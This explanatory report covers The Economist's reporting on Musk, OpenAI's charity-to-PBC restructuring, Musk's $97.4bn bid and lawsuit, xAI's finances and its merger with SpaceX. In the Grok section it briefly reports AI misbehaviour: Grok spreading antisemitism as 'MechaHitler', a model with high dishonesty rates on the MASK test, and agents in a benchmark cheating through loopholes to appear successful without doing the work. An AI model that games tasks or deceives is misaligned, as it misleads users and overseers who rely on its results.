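# The Economist's coverage of Elon Musk, xAI and the lawsuit against OpenAI

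## Background: The Economist, OpenAI's founding and Musk's departure

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, helped found the AI lab OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. OpenAI began as a charity but later took money from investors, and it became famous when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Musk set up a rival lab, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that its leaders had turned a charity he paid for into a business. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The Economist has covered the quarrel in news articles, columns and guest essays, and much of that coverage assumes readers know what happened between 2015 and 2023.

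The Economist is a British weekly, founded in 1843, that calls itself a newspaper. It is liberal in the nineteenth-century sense, favouring free trade and individual freedom and holding that government needs an excellent reason to take wealth or power from anyone. Almost none of its articles carry a byline. In a guide to its practices, The Economist says this is because it writes with a collective voice, with staff debating the leaders (its editorials) in weekly meetings and several people often working on one article. A leader therefore gives the paper's own position. Schumpeter, the weekly business column, is also unsigned, but one columnist writes it, and it is best read as argument. By Invitation publishes guest essays by outsiders, who nearly always sign them. In a newsletter, The Economist's *By Invitation* (2026), the section's editor listed among the year's authors Argentina's president,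 Spain's prime minister and a founder of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, whose views are unlikely to all match the paper's.

### A charity to rival Google

OpenAI grew out of a worry about Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind. Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* retells the story from court filings. Musk recalled asking Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen to people once someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. Page called him a "speciesist" for asking. Musk came to fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, would control the technology alone. In June 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, proposed that a foundation should own whatever the new lab built, and the foundation was eventually set up. He also proposed that a committee of himself,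 Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires settle the doubtful cases, but it never formed.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. Musk and Altman were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever led the research, and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Musk already had doubts about the legal form. Three weeks earlier he had written to Altman: "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). OpenAI (2024) released that email in a timeline meant to rebut his lawsuit.

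OpenAI also announced at its launch that donors had committed $1bn. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100m. In a post of March 2024, OpenAI (2024) quoted Musk telling them to name a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offering to cover whatever other donors did not. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the lawsuit, put Musk's gifts at about $38m in a ruling of January 2026, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. They included quarterly payments of $5m in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7m for office rent. OpenAI counts less than $45m from Musk and more than $90m from everyone else, while Ruwitch (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, gives over $44m for Musk. On any of these figures, the charity raised roughly an eighth of the advertised sum. *Non-profit motives*, apparently an Economist article of November 2023 though the copy online is unofficial,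 puts the total at about $130m and attributes the number to OpenAI.

### The argument over money

For its first year or so, OpenAI could hope to compete with Google on talent. Researchers could train a single model on only so many chips at once, so Google's extra machines let it run more experiments, but not much bigger ones. Then engineers learned to spread one training run across hundreds of chips. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he asked to go from 600 GPUs, the processors that train AI models, to 5,000, and guessed that AGI would need less than $10bn of hardware. Many corporate labs also had the advantage of belonging to companies with cloud businesses, so they did not pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019).

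By July 2017 Musk was open to a change of structure. Brockman described a meeting in a message to Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with the lab, and wrote that Musk thought a non-profit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". In August an OpenAI program beat leading professionals at the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

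Six weeks of bargaining over a for-profit company followed. Musk wanted to be chief executive, to appoint four directors and, by Zilis's account, to hold 50-60% of the equity. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, when he would be satisfied with a quarter of the influence. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public-benefit corporation (PBC) to serve as the new OpenAI. A PBC is a for-profit company legally committed to weighing a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

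Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the terms offered Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", which was what they had all feared from Hassabis. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment and did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive. Musk replied that day that they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

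Two more schemes came up that winter. One was an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have sold a new cryptocurrency to raise $10bn. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) dates the idea to January 2018 and says Musk agreed to it in the middle of the month and dropped it by the end. In an email of 31 January, he wrote that a coin sale would bring "a massive loss of credibility". The other scheme was to fold OpenAI into Tesla, which Musk considered the only company with any hope of matching Google. The best-known phrase from these exchanges, that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", comes from an email that Musk forwarded in early February with the comment "exactly right". OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla.

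Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would remove a conflict of interest, because Tesla was recruiting AI researchers for its self-driving cars. *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024) reports that he has since also cited disagreements over the lab's direction. He kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, although he had little faith in the lab. In December 2018 he wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

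### Two accounts of the break

Musk says Altman and Brockman promised him a lasting charity that would share its technology, then broke the promise after he had donated. The evidence for this is stronger than OpenAI's blog posts suggest. After his email of 20 September, both men let him know that they wanted to keep the non-profit. Yet in November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say he was committed to it: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (The founders used "b-corp" to mean a public-benefit corporation.) In March 2018, weeks after Musk left the board, Altman described plans for a commercial venture to Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal message whether the big donors knew about them.

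OpenAI says Musk accepted the need for a for-profit arm, demanded control of it and left when his partners refused. The emails support the first two claims. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but in Brockman's notes of the call his sentence continues "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". The third claim is slightly oversimplified, since Musk resigned five months after the refusal, with two further schemes in between.

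OpenAI also disputes the reading of Brockman's November notes. It says he and Sutskever were considering specific terms from Musk: two more board seats for him, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted, by OpenAI's account, because they thought it would be dishonest to agree to those terms and convert the charity later. This is plausible, but it explains the September assurances less well, and OpenAI, as a defendant, had good reason to choose its excerpts carefully.

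The two sides' accounts overlap more than either admits. Musk was willing to have a for-profit arm if he ran it, and his partners told him they would stay with the non-profit while at least two of them privately preferred something else. Musk could have known where things were heading from August 2018, when Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm. He did not reply. But the judge found no evidence that Altman ever told him how high the cap on investors' profits was, or how much of the charity's property had been transferred.

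### How a charity came to control a company with investors

A charity has no shareholders and cannot sell a stake in itself, but it can own a company that sells claims on its profits without giving buyers any say in how it is run. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm of this kind, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. The charity, governed by its board, owned a management company that controlled OpenAI LP. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes this chain of control as still in place in September 2025. Investors and employees were limited partners with a right to returns.

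OpenAI capped those returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. OpenAI also announced that only a minority of the charity's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and that those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the later restructuring, quotes an operating agreement under which the duty to the mission takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The charity's board could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licence to new technology would stop.

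Microsoft, OpenAI's most important investor, put in its first $1bn in July 2019 and agreed to build OpenAI a supercomputer and be its only cloud supplier. The judge's order gives the terms of Microsoft's three main investments up to 2023, and the multiples can be calculated from those terms.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Ceiling on its return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1bn | $20bn | 20 |
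| March 2021 | $2bn | $12bn | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10bn | $60bn, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 |

The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment, which does not match these figures, but it correctly states that Microsoft had no seat on the charity's board. Microsoft does have a link to The Economist's board. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, became a non-executive director of the newspaper's parent company in 2019, and the World Economic Forum's undated biography, *Mustafa Suleyman*, lists that post alongside his job as head of Microsoft AI. Nobody can become editor of The Economist without the consent of a separate body of trustees, so the link does not prove bias, but readers of the newspaper's OpenAI coverage should know about it.

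The arrangement becomes harder to sustain as the sums grow. An investor with $1bn at stake may accept a cap on returns and no vote in exchange for an interesting bet. Someone investing ten times as much will want more say or more of the upside, but the directors owe their duty to the mission. The last row of the table shows one possible concession, a cap that rises by 20% a year and so doubles about every four years. Meanwhile, the charity's own share moved further out of reach. OpenAI's witness testified that the overall profit cap was "north of $250 billion", and investors had to receive that much before the charity received any of the residual.

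The charity's control had also weakened in practice. It had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit arm, which left the board with little beyond its legal authority over the people in charge. In November 2023 the directors used that authority to fire Altman. Microsoft helped drive the push to bring him back, Chan and colleagues report, and most of the old board resigned. Altman had been looking for a way out of the structure since at least February 2022, when he shared plans with Microsoft that included removing the charity from formal control. The 2025 restructuring made the for-profit arm a PBC but, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, left the charity in control.

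### xAI and the first Grok

OpenAI's timeline dates the founding of xAI to March 2023. That month Musk signed an open letter calling on AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He launched xAI publicly in July. He thought a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting and so be inclined to help it survive.

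xAI released its first product, Grok, to a small group of testers in early November. Fortune's *xAI’s ‘rebellious’ Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* describes it as a sarcastic chatbot modelled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Grok drew on posts from X, the social network Musk had bought the year before, and xAI planned to offer it first to subscribers on X's $16-a-month tier. David Meyer, who wrote the piece, thought a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" was an odd first demonstration of safe AI, but he was more impressed by how quickly xAI had developed it. xAI reported that after about two months of training, Grok beat OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 model but trailed GPT-4. On those results, Grok fell outside the pause that Musk had asked for.

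## The rivalry and OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

On 26 May 2024 xAI announced that it had raised $6bn at a valuation of $24bn, from investors including the venture-capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Within days The Economist published an article on whether Musk could compete with OpenAI and the other leading labs. Al Majalla reprinted the article in full as *Can Elon Musk’s xAI take on OpenAI?*

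The Economist thought xAI had several advantages. X gave it a large supply of human conversation to train on, and it might also get footage from Tesla's cars. Oracle, a software and cloud-computing company, was renting it servers. xAI had also hired engineers from Google and Microsoft, and founders of other start-ups complained that they could not match its pay. Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital, a venture-capital firm, said all this had helped xAI "develop high-performing models from a standing start".

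Even so, the article was sceptical. Musk was also busy with five other companies and several lawsuits. Users could switch easily between models and had no particular reason to choose Grok. OpenAI had more money and better access to computing power, which might force xAI to settle for smaller, cheaper and somewhat weaker models. The article also said that Musk had left OpenAI after falling out with "its boss, Sam Altman". That is too simple, since Altman did not yet run the lab in 2018, and the written objections to Musk's terms had come from Sutskever and Brockman.

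The doubts about computing power became outdated fastest. Musk had reportedly told investors he wanted a giant supercomputer running by late 2025. xAI switched one on in Memphis in September 2024. It had 100,000 Nvidia GPUs and cost an estimated $4.5bn.

### The "knife fight"

An Australian news site reprinted the second article, from November 2024, as The Economist's *Elon Musk’s xAI goes after Sam Altman’s OpenAI*. Its main new fact was the Memphis machine, which it described as the world's biggest supercomputer. It reported that Musk had promised to double the machine's size within months. xAI's reported valuation had doubled to $50bn. The company was raising another $5bn on top of May's $6bn, while OpenAI had raised $6.6bn that year. xAI was therefore on course to raise more than OpenAI in 2024, although The Economist had counted money among OpenAI's advantages six months earlier.

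The article gave more weight this time to Musk's other companies. Tesla's cameras and SpaceX's satellites collect data about the physical world that few AI labs can get. Some investors resented Musk's habit of taking from one company to help another, but he argued that xAI would eventually help him build self-driving taxis and humanoid robots. One venture capitalist thought these ambitions also appealed to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's boss, which might help xAI get scarce chips.

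The Economist still called xAI the underdog. It expected Microsoft to spend more than $150bn on capital projects in 2024-25, mostly on chips and data centres. It also put OpenAI's share of the market for language models at roughly 70%, including OpenAI models sold by Microsoft. The article doesn't give a source for that figure or explain whether it measures revenue, users or something else, so it supports little beyond the claim that OpenAI was well ahead.

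In the article, The Economist worried that Musk would turn ordinary competition into a "knife fight". He had just added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission, an American antitrust regulator, was already looking into Microsoft's ties with OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's investors feared that Musk would use his influence with Donald Trump, then president-elect, to push the inquiry further. The Economist criticised OpenAI too. A person close to the company had described it as a champion in America's technology race with China, which the newspaper thought came worryingly close to using patriotism to promote the company. It wanted xAI and OpenAI to compete for customers without involving politics.

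One would expect this from a newspaper with The Economist's liberal views, and it is fair to both companies. But it treats the quarrel as a contest between two businesses, and dismisses the argument over what the founders had meant in 2015 as "silly". By then public officials were already examining OpenAI's legal form. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney-general, had begun reviewing the company's plans on 9 October, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI is registered in Delaware, where the attorney-general represents the beneficiaries of charities, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

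### Musk's offer for the charity

OpenAI initially proposed a restructuring in which the charity would have given up its oversight of the business in exchange for a stake in the new company. In February 2025, while OpenAI was still negotiating the size of that stake, Musk and a group of investors offered to buy the charity's assets. *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* (Mathews, 2025) reported from their letter of intent that they would pay $97.375bn in cash and wanted to examine OpenAI's financial projections first.

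Altman refused at once and offered to buy Twitter (the old name of X) for a tenth of what Musk had bid. The board rejected the bid on 14 February. Metz (2025) quoted its chairman, Bret Taylor, calling the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition".

The Economist reached the same view of Musk's motives in an article that month. It called the bid a spoiler, an offer that can damage a rival's plans even if nobody accepts it. It suggested that the bid was probably aimed more at the attorneys-general of Delaware and California (where OpenAI has its headquarters) than at the board.

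The argument starts from charity law, which bars a charity's directors from handing its property to private investors for less than it is worth. OpenAI's charity therefore had to receive fair value if it gave up control of the business and its right to all profits above the investors' caps. The two attorneys-general could intervene if it received less. In December Jennings had told the court in Musk's lawsuit that she would check whether any deal met Delaware's test of "entire fairness", which covers both the price and how the directors arrive at it.

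Nobody knew what fair value was, because no one had ever sold control of a company like this. *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, collects press reports of what OpenAI planned to give the charity. The reported figure was at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5bn, in October 2024, and perhaps only $30bn in late January. Musk's offer allowed the attorneys-general to ask why the charity should accept $30bn when somebody had offered more than three times as much in cash. In that sense the bid set a floor, though not a legally binding one.

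OpenAI would pay the charity in shares, so a higher floor meant less equity for everyone else. The size of the reduction depended on the value of the whole company. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157bn in 2024, and by February 2025 it was discussing a valuation of up to $300bn.

| | OpenAI worth $157bn | OpenAI worth $300bn |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's share if it receives $30bn | 19% | 10% |
| Charity's share if it receives $97.4bn | 62% | 32% |
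| Left for everyone else at $97.4bn | 38% | 68% |

At the older valuation, the $97.4bn floor would have made the plan unworkable, because the charity would have owned most of the company. At $300bn it was expensive but bearable. OpenAI was also trying to raise about $40bn, mainly from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. If the $300bn included that money, the new investors would get about 13%. Microsoft, OpenAI's staff and the earlier investors would then share 77% if the charity's stake were valued at $30bn, but only 54% if it were valued at $97.4bn. Their combined share would be nearly a third smaller than they had expected, and any of them could hold up the deal.

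Delay also threatened OpenAI, because the investors who put in $6.6bn in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not complete its conversion within two years. A long argument with two attorneys-general about the right price could therefore hurt OpenAI even if it eventually won.

But the board may not have had to seek the highest price. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), told The Economist that the directors' duty is to pursue OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to build superhuman intelligence that is safe and benefits everyone. They could reasonably conclude that selling to a competitor would not serve that purpose at any price. OpenAI's lawyers made the same point in refusing the bid, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer* quotes one of them saying that "it is not up to a competitor" to judge what is best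 for the mission.

Horwitz took the attorneys-general more seriously than OpenAI did. People inside the company thought it absurd that officials in two states run by Democrats would give in to an ally of Trump. She replied that the officials had clear law to apply. A charity that sells its property too cheaply has a legal problem even if a rival with an interest in the outcome points it out.

### Whether OpenAI was underpaying its charity

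Obsolete also thought Musk wanted to disrupt the restructuring, but argued that he had a point, because the amounts under discussion were far too low for what the charity was giving up. Buyers usually pay a premium for control of a company, which the newsletter put at 20-30% of its value, and sometimes as much as 70%. At a $300bn valuation, control alone would be worth $60bn to $210bn.

This calculation is rough. An ordinary buyer values control because he can use it to make money for himself, which a charity's directors may not do. It is not obvious how to price control that can only be used for the benefit of humanity. Encode, an advocacy group that supported Musk's side in court, argued that control over AGI was a priceless charitable asset that OpenAI should not sell. Michael Dorff, who runs a business-law institute at UCLA, told Obsolete that if AGI came within five years, control "could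 be worth almost infinite amounts of money".

These objections make it hard to say that $97.4bn was the right price, but they don't make $30bn easier to defend. At $30bn, the charity would have received a tenth of a $300bn company in exchange for control of all of it and a claim on the profits above the caps. The Economist accepted that the bid would make a valuation below $97bn harder to justify, but said little about whether such a valuation would have been fair in the first place.

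Musk's filings fit both readings. On 12 February his lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion. Otherwise, they wrote, the charity must receive what "an arms-length buyer will pay for its assets", according to a Reuters report on Zawya. Someone who only wanted to own OpenAI would not offer to withdraw so easily, but someone worried about the charity might, as might someone who wanted OpenAI stuck with a structure that investors disliked. Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*, thought Musk probably wanted the uncertainty. The Economist's reading of his motives seems right, given that he owned a direct competitor, but it does not settle the question of price.

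### The change of plan in May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, and ordinary shares would replace the capped returns. Altman told employees that caps had made sense when it looked as if one lab might dominate the field, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

OpenAI attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys-general. Jennings said more bluntly that it followed "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. The attorneys-general had also heard from people other than Musk. In April a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

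The reversal was a smaller concession to the critics than it first appeared, because employees and investors could now earn unlimited returns (Refinitiv, 2025). OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) had already told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because they could not buy ordinary equity, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new structure. The letter also accused Musk of a "campaign of harassment and misinformation". OpenAI had an interest in arguing that the change was necessary, but SoftBank's terms support its claim. ProMarket (2025) reported that SoftBank could cut its $40bn investment to $20bn if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year.

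Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in non-profit law at UCLA, told ProMarket that she needed to see the details before judging whether the new plan preserved the charity's purpose. The charity would own a large minority stake in the public benefit corporation, so its control would depend on special voting rights.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, Microsoft owns about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors own 47%. The charity's stake was worth about $130bn, which implies that the whole company was worth roughly $500bn, as Caixin's *GPT Weekly* (2025) noted. The charity also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

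In exchange, the charity gave up its claim to everything above the investors' caps. Those caps totalled a little over $250bn, so on a simple reading the charity would have received nothing from the first $250bn of profits paid out and everything after that. With 26% of all payouts, it does better than before until the total reaches about $340bn, and worse beyond that. If OpenAI ever paid out $1trn, the charity would receive $260bn, compared with $750bn under the old terms. This calculation leaves out annual rises in some caps and the warrant, a separate capped stake that the charity held. Broadly, though, the trade gave the charity more in the ordinary cases and much less if OpenAI becomes as profitable as its founders hoped.

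The charity controls the PBC through a special class of shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or give anyone else a vote on directors. The charity must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. On safety questions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the charity's board can halt a model's release.

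The charity's directors hold these powers on paper, but at closing all but one of them were also directors of the PBC. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and a second director was to leave the PBC's board within a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, who called the charity's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The charity's board arguably did so when it fired Altman in November 2023, but his return within days tends to support Weissman's view.

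Both attorneys-general also considered the deal's financial terms. Jennings hired Moelis, an investment bank, to advise her. Bonta agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representations, including that the deal was financially "fair or reasonable" to the charity. Neither office explained how it had judged the price or mentioned Musk's bid in its announcement or agreement.

The Economist's daily news podcast covered the deal the next day in *OpenAI announces restructuring; Hurricane Melissa hits Jamaica, and more* (2025). The episode summary has one line on the deal, which it presents as an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. That is reasonable for a business audience. Fortune (2025) called the negotiations with Microsoft, which took nearly a year, OpenAI's main obstacle to finishing the restructuring. But the line leaves out the charity and the two officials whose consent OpenAI also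 needed.

### How the forecast held up

The Economist had thought Musk unlikely to gain control of OpenAI, and he did not. It also predicted that his bid could complicate OpenAI's future by making it harder to value the charity's assets at less than $97bn. At first sight, this came true too. In September 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) promised the charity a stake worth more than $100bn, just above Musk's offer, and the charity ended up with one worth $130bn.

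Musk's bid looks less important when the charity's stake is measured as a percentage. The charity received 26% of the company, almost exactly the "at least 25%" that the press had reported four months before Musk made his offer. Its stake passed $97.4bn because OpenAI's valuation rose. At a valuation of $300bn, 26% would have been worth $78bn, nearly $20bn less than the bid, and the stake would have matched the bid only at about $375bn. The bid may still have stopped OpenAI from giving the charity as little as the $30bn reported in January, but nothing in the attorneys-general's published terms confirms this.

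The bid also did not squeeze out investors or deter SoftBank. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank had approved the remaining $22.5bn of its investment a few days before the restructuring closed, on condition that the restructuring was completed.

The Economist was most useful in pointing readers to the attorneys-general, who turned out to matter a great deal, although Musk's bid did not prompt Jennings's review, which had begun four months earlier. The article did not foresee the form their influence would take. It assumed that the charity would give up control and that the dispute would be over the price. Instead the charity kept control and still received about a quarter of the company, a better deal than OpenAI seems to have had in mind in October 2024.

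The day after the restructuring closed, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, promised to keep fighting it in court. "The AGs cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct," he said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

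## Grok, xAI's finances and the merger with SpaceX, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, as OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys-general, The Economist published *Artificially incautious*, a briefing on AI labs' safety practices. It argued that the race to build AGI left companies little time for caution. The briefing drew on a report card by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the campaign group behind the pause letter that Musk had signed in 2023. FLI found that only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were making "meaningful efforts" to check whether their models posed large-scale risks. xAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had published no such work.

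The briefing also listed xAI's releases that month: an AI companion for erotic role-play; an update, quickly reversed, after which Grok spread antisemitism, praised the Holocaust and called itself "MechaHitler"; and a $300-a-month model that looked up Musk's posts when users asked for its opinion on contentious topics. An Associated Press report in The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), confirms that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts, but says it did so only sometimes.

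xAI answered the complaint about testing within weeks. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, had criticised the company on 17 July for publishing nothing. On 20 August it released xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which describes tests of whether Grok refuses to help with weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material. The card also covers attempts to make the model less deceptive and manipulative. FLI's finding was therefore fair when The Economist repeated it, but soon out of date.

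xAI's new rules did not bind it very tightly. The company had set a limit of 50% on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a test called MASK. About a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%, as a post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out. In the model card published with the release, xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant, but it did not directly acknowledge breaking the limit. Those arguments may make this particular model low-risk, but it also means that xAI set aside its own limit almost at once.

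Over Christmas 2025 X launched an image generator that people widely used to make nude deepfakes, reportedly including some of children. In February 2026 The Economist mentioned this in its article on the SpaceX merger. By then the European Union and Britain were investigating X, and French authorities had raided its Paris offices. Musk denied that the company had done anything wrong.

xAI has since published more about its testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers try to trick it, and that outside evaluators saw an early version. FLI's grades did not improve. In December 2025 xAI's were among the worst, according to Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*. By July 2026 xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh and failed outright, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even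 as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Anthropic came first with only a C+.

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a more direct measure of behaviour. One of its tests gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat by exploiting a loophole to appear successful without doing the work. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Of the 20 models tested, only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, at 62.8%. This does not contradict xAI's model card, because a model can refuse dangerous requests and still cheat on harmless ones. The results do seem to support The Economist's low opinion of Grok's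 reliability.

### Grok and the Pentagon

In March 2026, The Economist's briefing *Accelerate like hell* said Grok was "widely considered buggier and less reliable". The Pentagon had just cleared Grok for use on classified military data, which until then only Anthropic's model, Claude, had been allowed to handle. The briefing cited no source for this opinion, but Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reported that officials shared it and expected that replacing Claude with Grok would be a challenge.

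The briefing does not explain why the Pentagon would clear a model it thought was worse. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was threatening to punish it. xAI accepted any use the department considered lawful. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) noted that the Pentagon might soon need a replacement for Claude. Grok's clearance is therefore better evidence of xAI's willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms than of the model's quality.

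Anthropic also sponsors The Economist's "Insider" shows. A leader about the same dispute, *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic*, discloses the sponsorship, but the briefing comparing Claude with Grok does not.

### The merger with SpaceX

xAI acquired X, another of Musk's companies, in March 2025. On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would merge with xAI. SpaceX's investors would get 80% of the combined company, valued at $1.25trn, and xAI's owners the rest. An Australian news site ran The Economist's February article as *What is Elon Musk up to?* and added in its headline that the merger "makes little business sense". The article itself is slightly milder, calling the commercial rationale "shaky".

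The merger valued xAI at $250bn, a fifth of the combined $1.25trn. Osinga's *The world this wiki*, an AI-written digest of The Economist's articles, puts xAI's 2025 sales at about $500m from Grok and perhaps $3bn from X. On those figures, xAI was valued at about 70 times its yearly sales. OpenAI, with sales of about $13bn and a valuation of roughly $500bn in October 2025, was valued at about 38 times. Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX, so no independent buyer had tested xAI's price in the merger.

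Musk said the deal was meant to put data centres in orbit. Solar panels get more sunlight above the atmosphere, data centres there need no planning permission, and SpaceX's Starlink satellites could send the results back to Earth. The Economist replied that engineers did not know whether today's chips would survive repeated exposure to cosmic rays, and that launches were still expensive. Starship, the rocket meant to make them much cheaper, was behind schedule and had not reached orbit.

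Osinga's digest records Musk's claim that space would be the cheapest place for computing within two to three years, and a study in which Google researchers expected launch costs to stay too high for at least a decade. It puts SpaceX's cost of reaching orbit at around $1,000 a kilogram and the company's target for Starship at $185. Even if Musk eventually turned out to be right, xAI was already competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Economist wrote that xAI "urgently needs to secure more computing power", and orbiting data centres could not supply it in time.

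The newspaper therefore suspected a financial motive. xAI was reportedly burning nearly $1bn a month, or up to $12bn a year. SpaceX reportedly made $8bn in 2025 before depreciation and amortisation, enough to cover only about two-thirds of xAI's needs. Those profits were in practice already committed, because Starlink and the rocket business together spent $8bn on capital projects that year, according to a table by the venture capitalist Tunguz based on SpaceX's later listing documents. Any money for xAI would have to come from new investors, borrowing or cuts to the space programme. The Economist foresaw this conflict and warned that subsidising xAI could draw investment away from Starship.

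xAI also brought liabilities. X still owed about $12bn from Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. If the investigations went badly, the European Union could fine it up to 6% of global revenue and Britain up to 10%. The Economist thought it unclear whether SpaceX's revenue would now count, and the answer matters a good deal. On the AI unit's 2025 revenue of $3.2bn, which includes X, the two maximum fines come to about $500m. On the merged company's $18.7bn they come to about $3bn.

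The last worry was overlapping ownership. Google owned 7% of SpaceX and 14% of Anthropic, so the merger gave it a stake in a second competitor to its own models. Nvidia had invested $2bn in xAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's chips, so if xAI failed, Nvidia would lose both its investment and a customer. Tesla had also invested $2bn in xAI. Such arrangements can suit everyone involved while AI is booming, but they make demand look more independent than it is.

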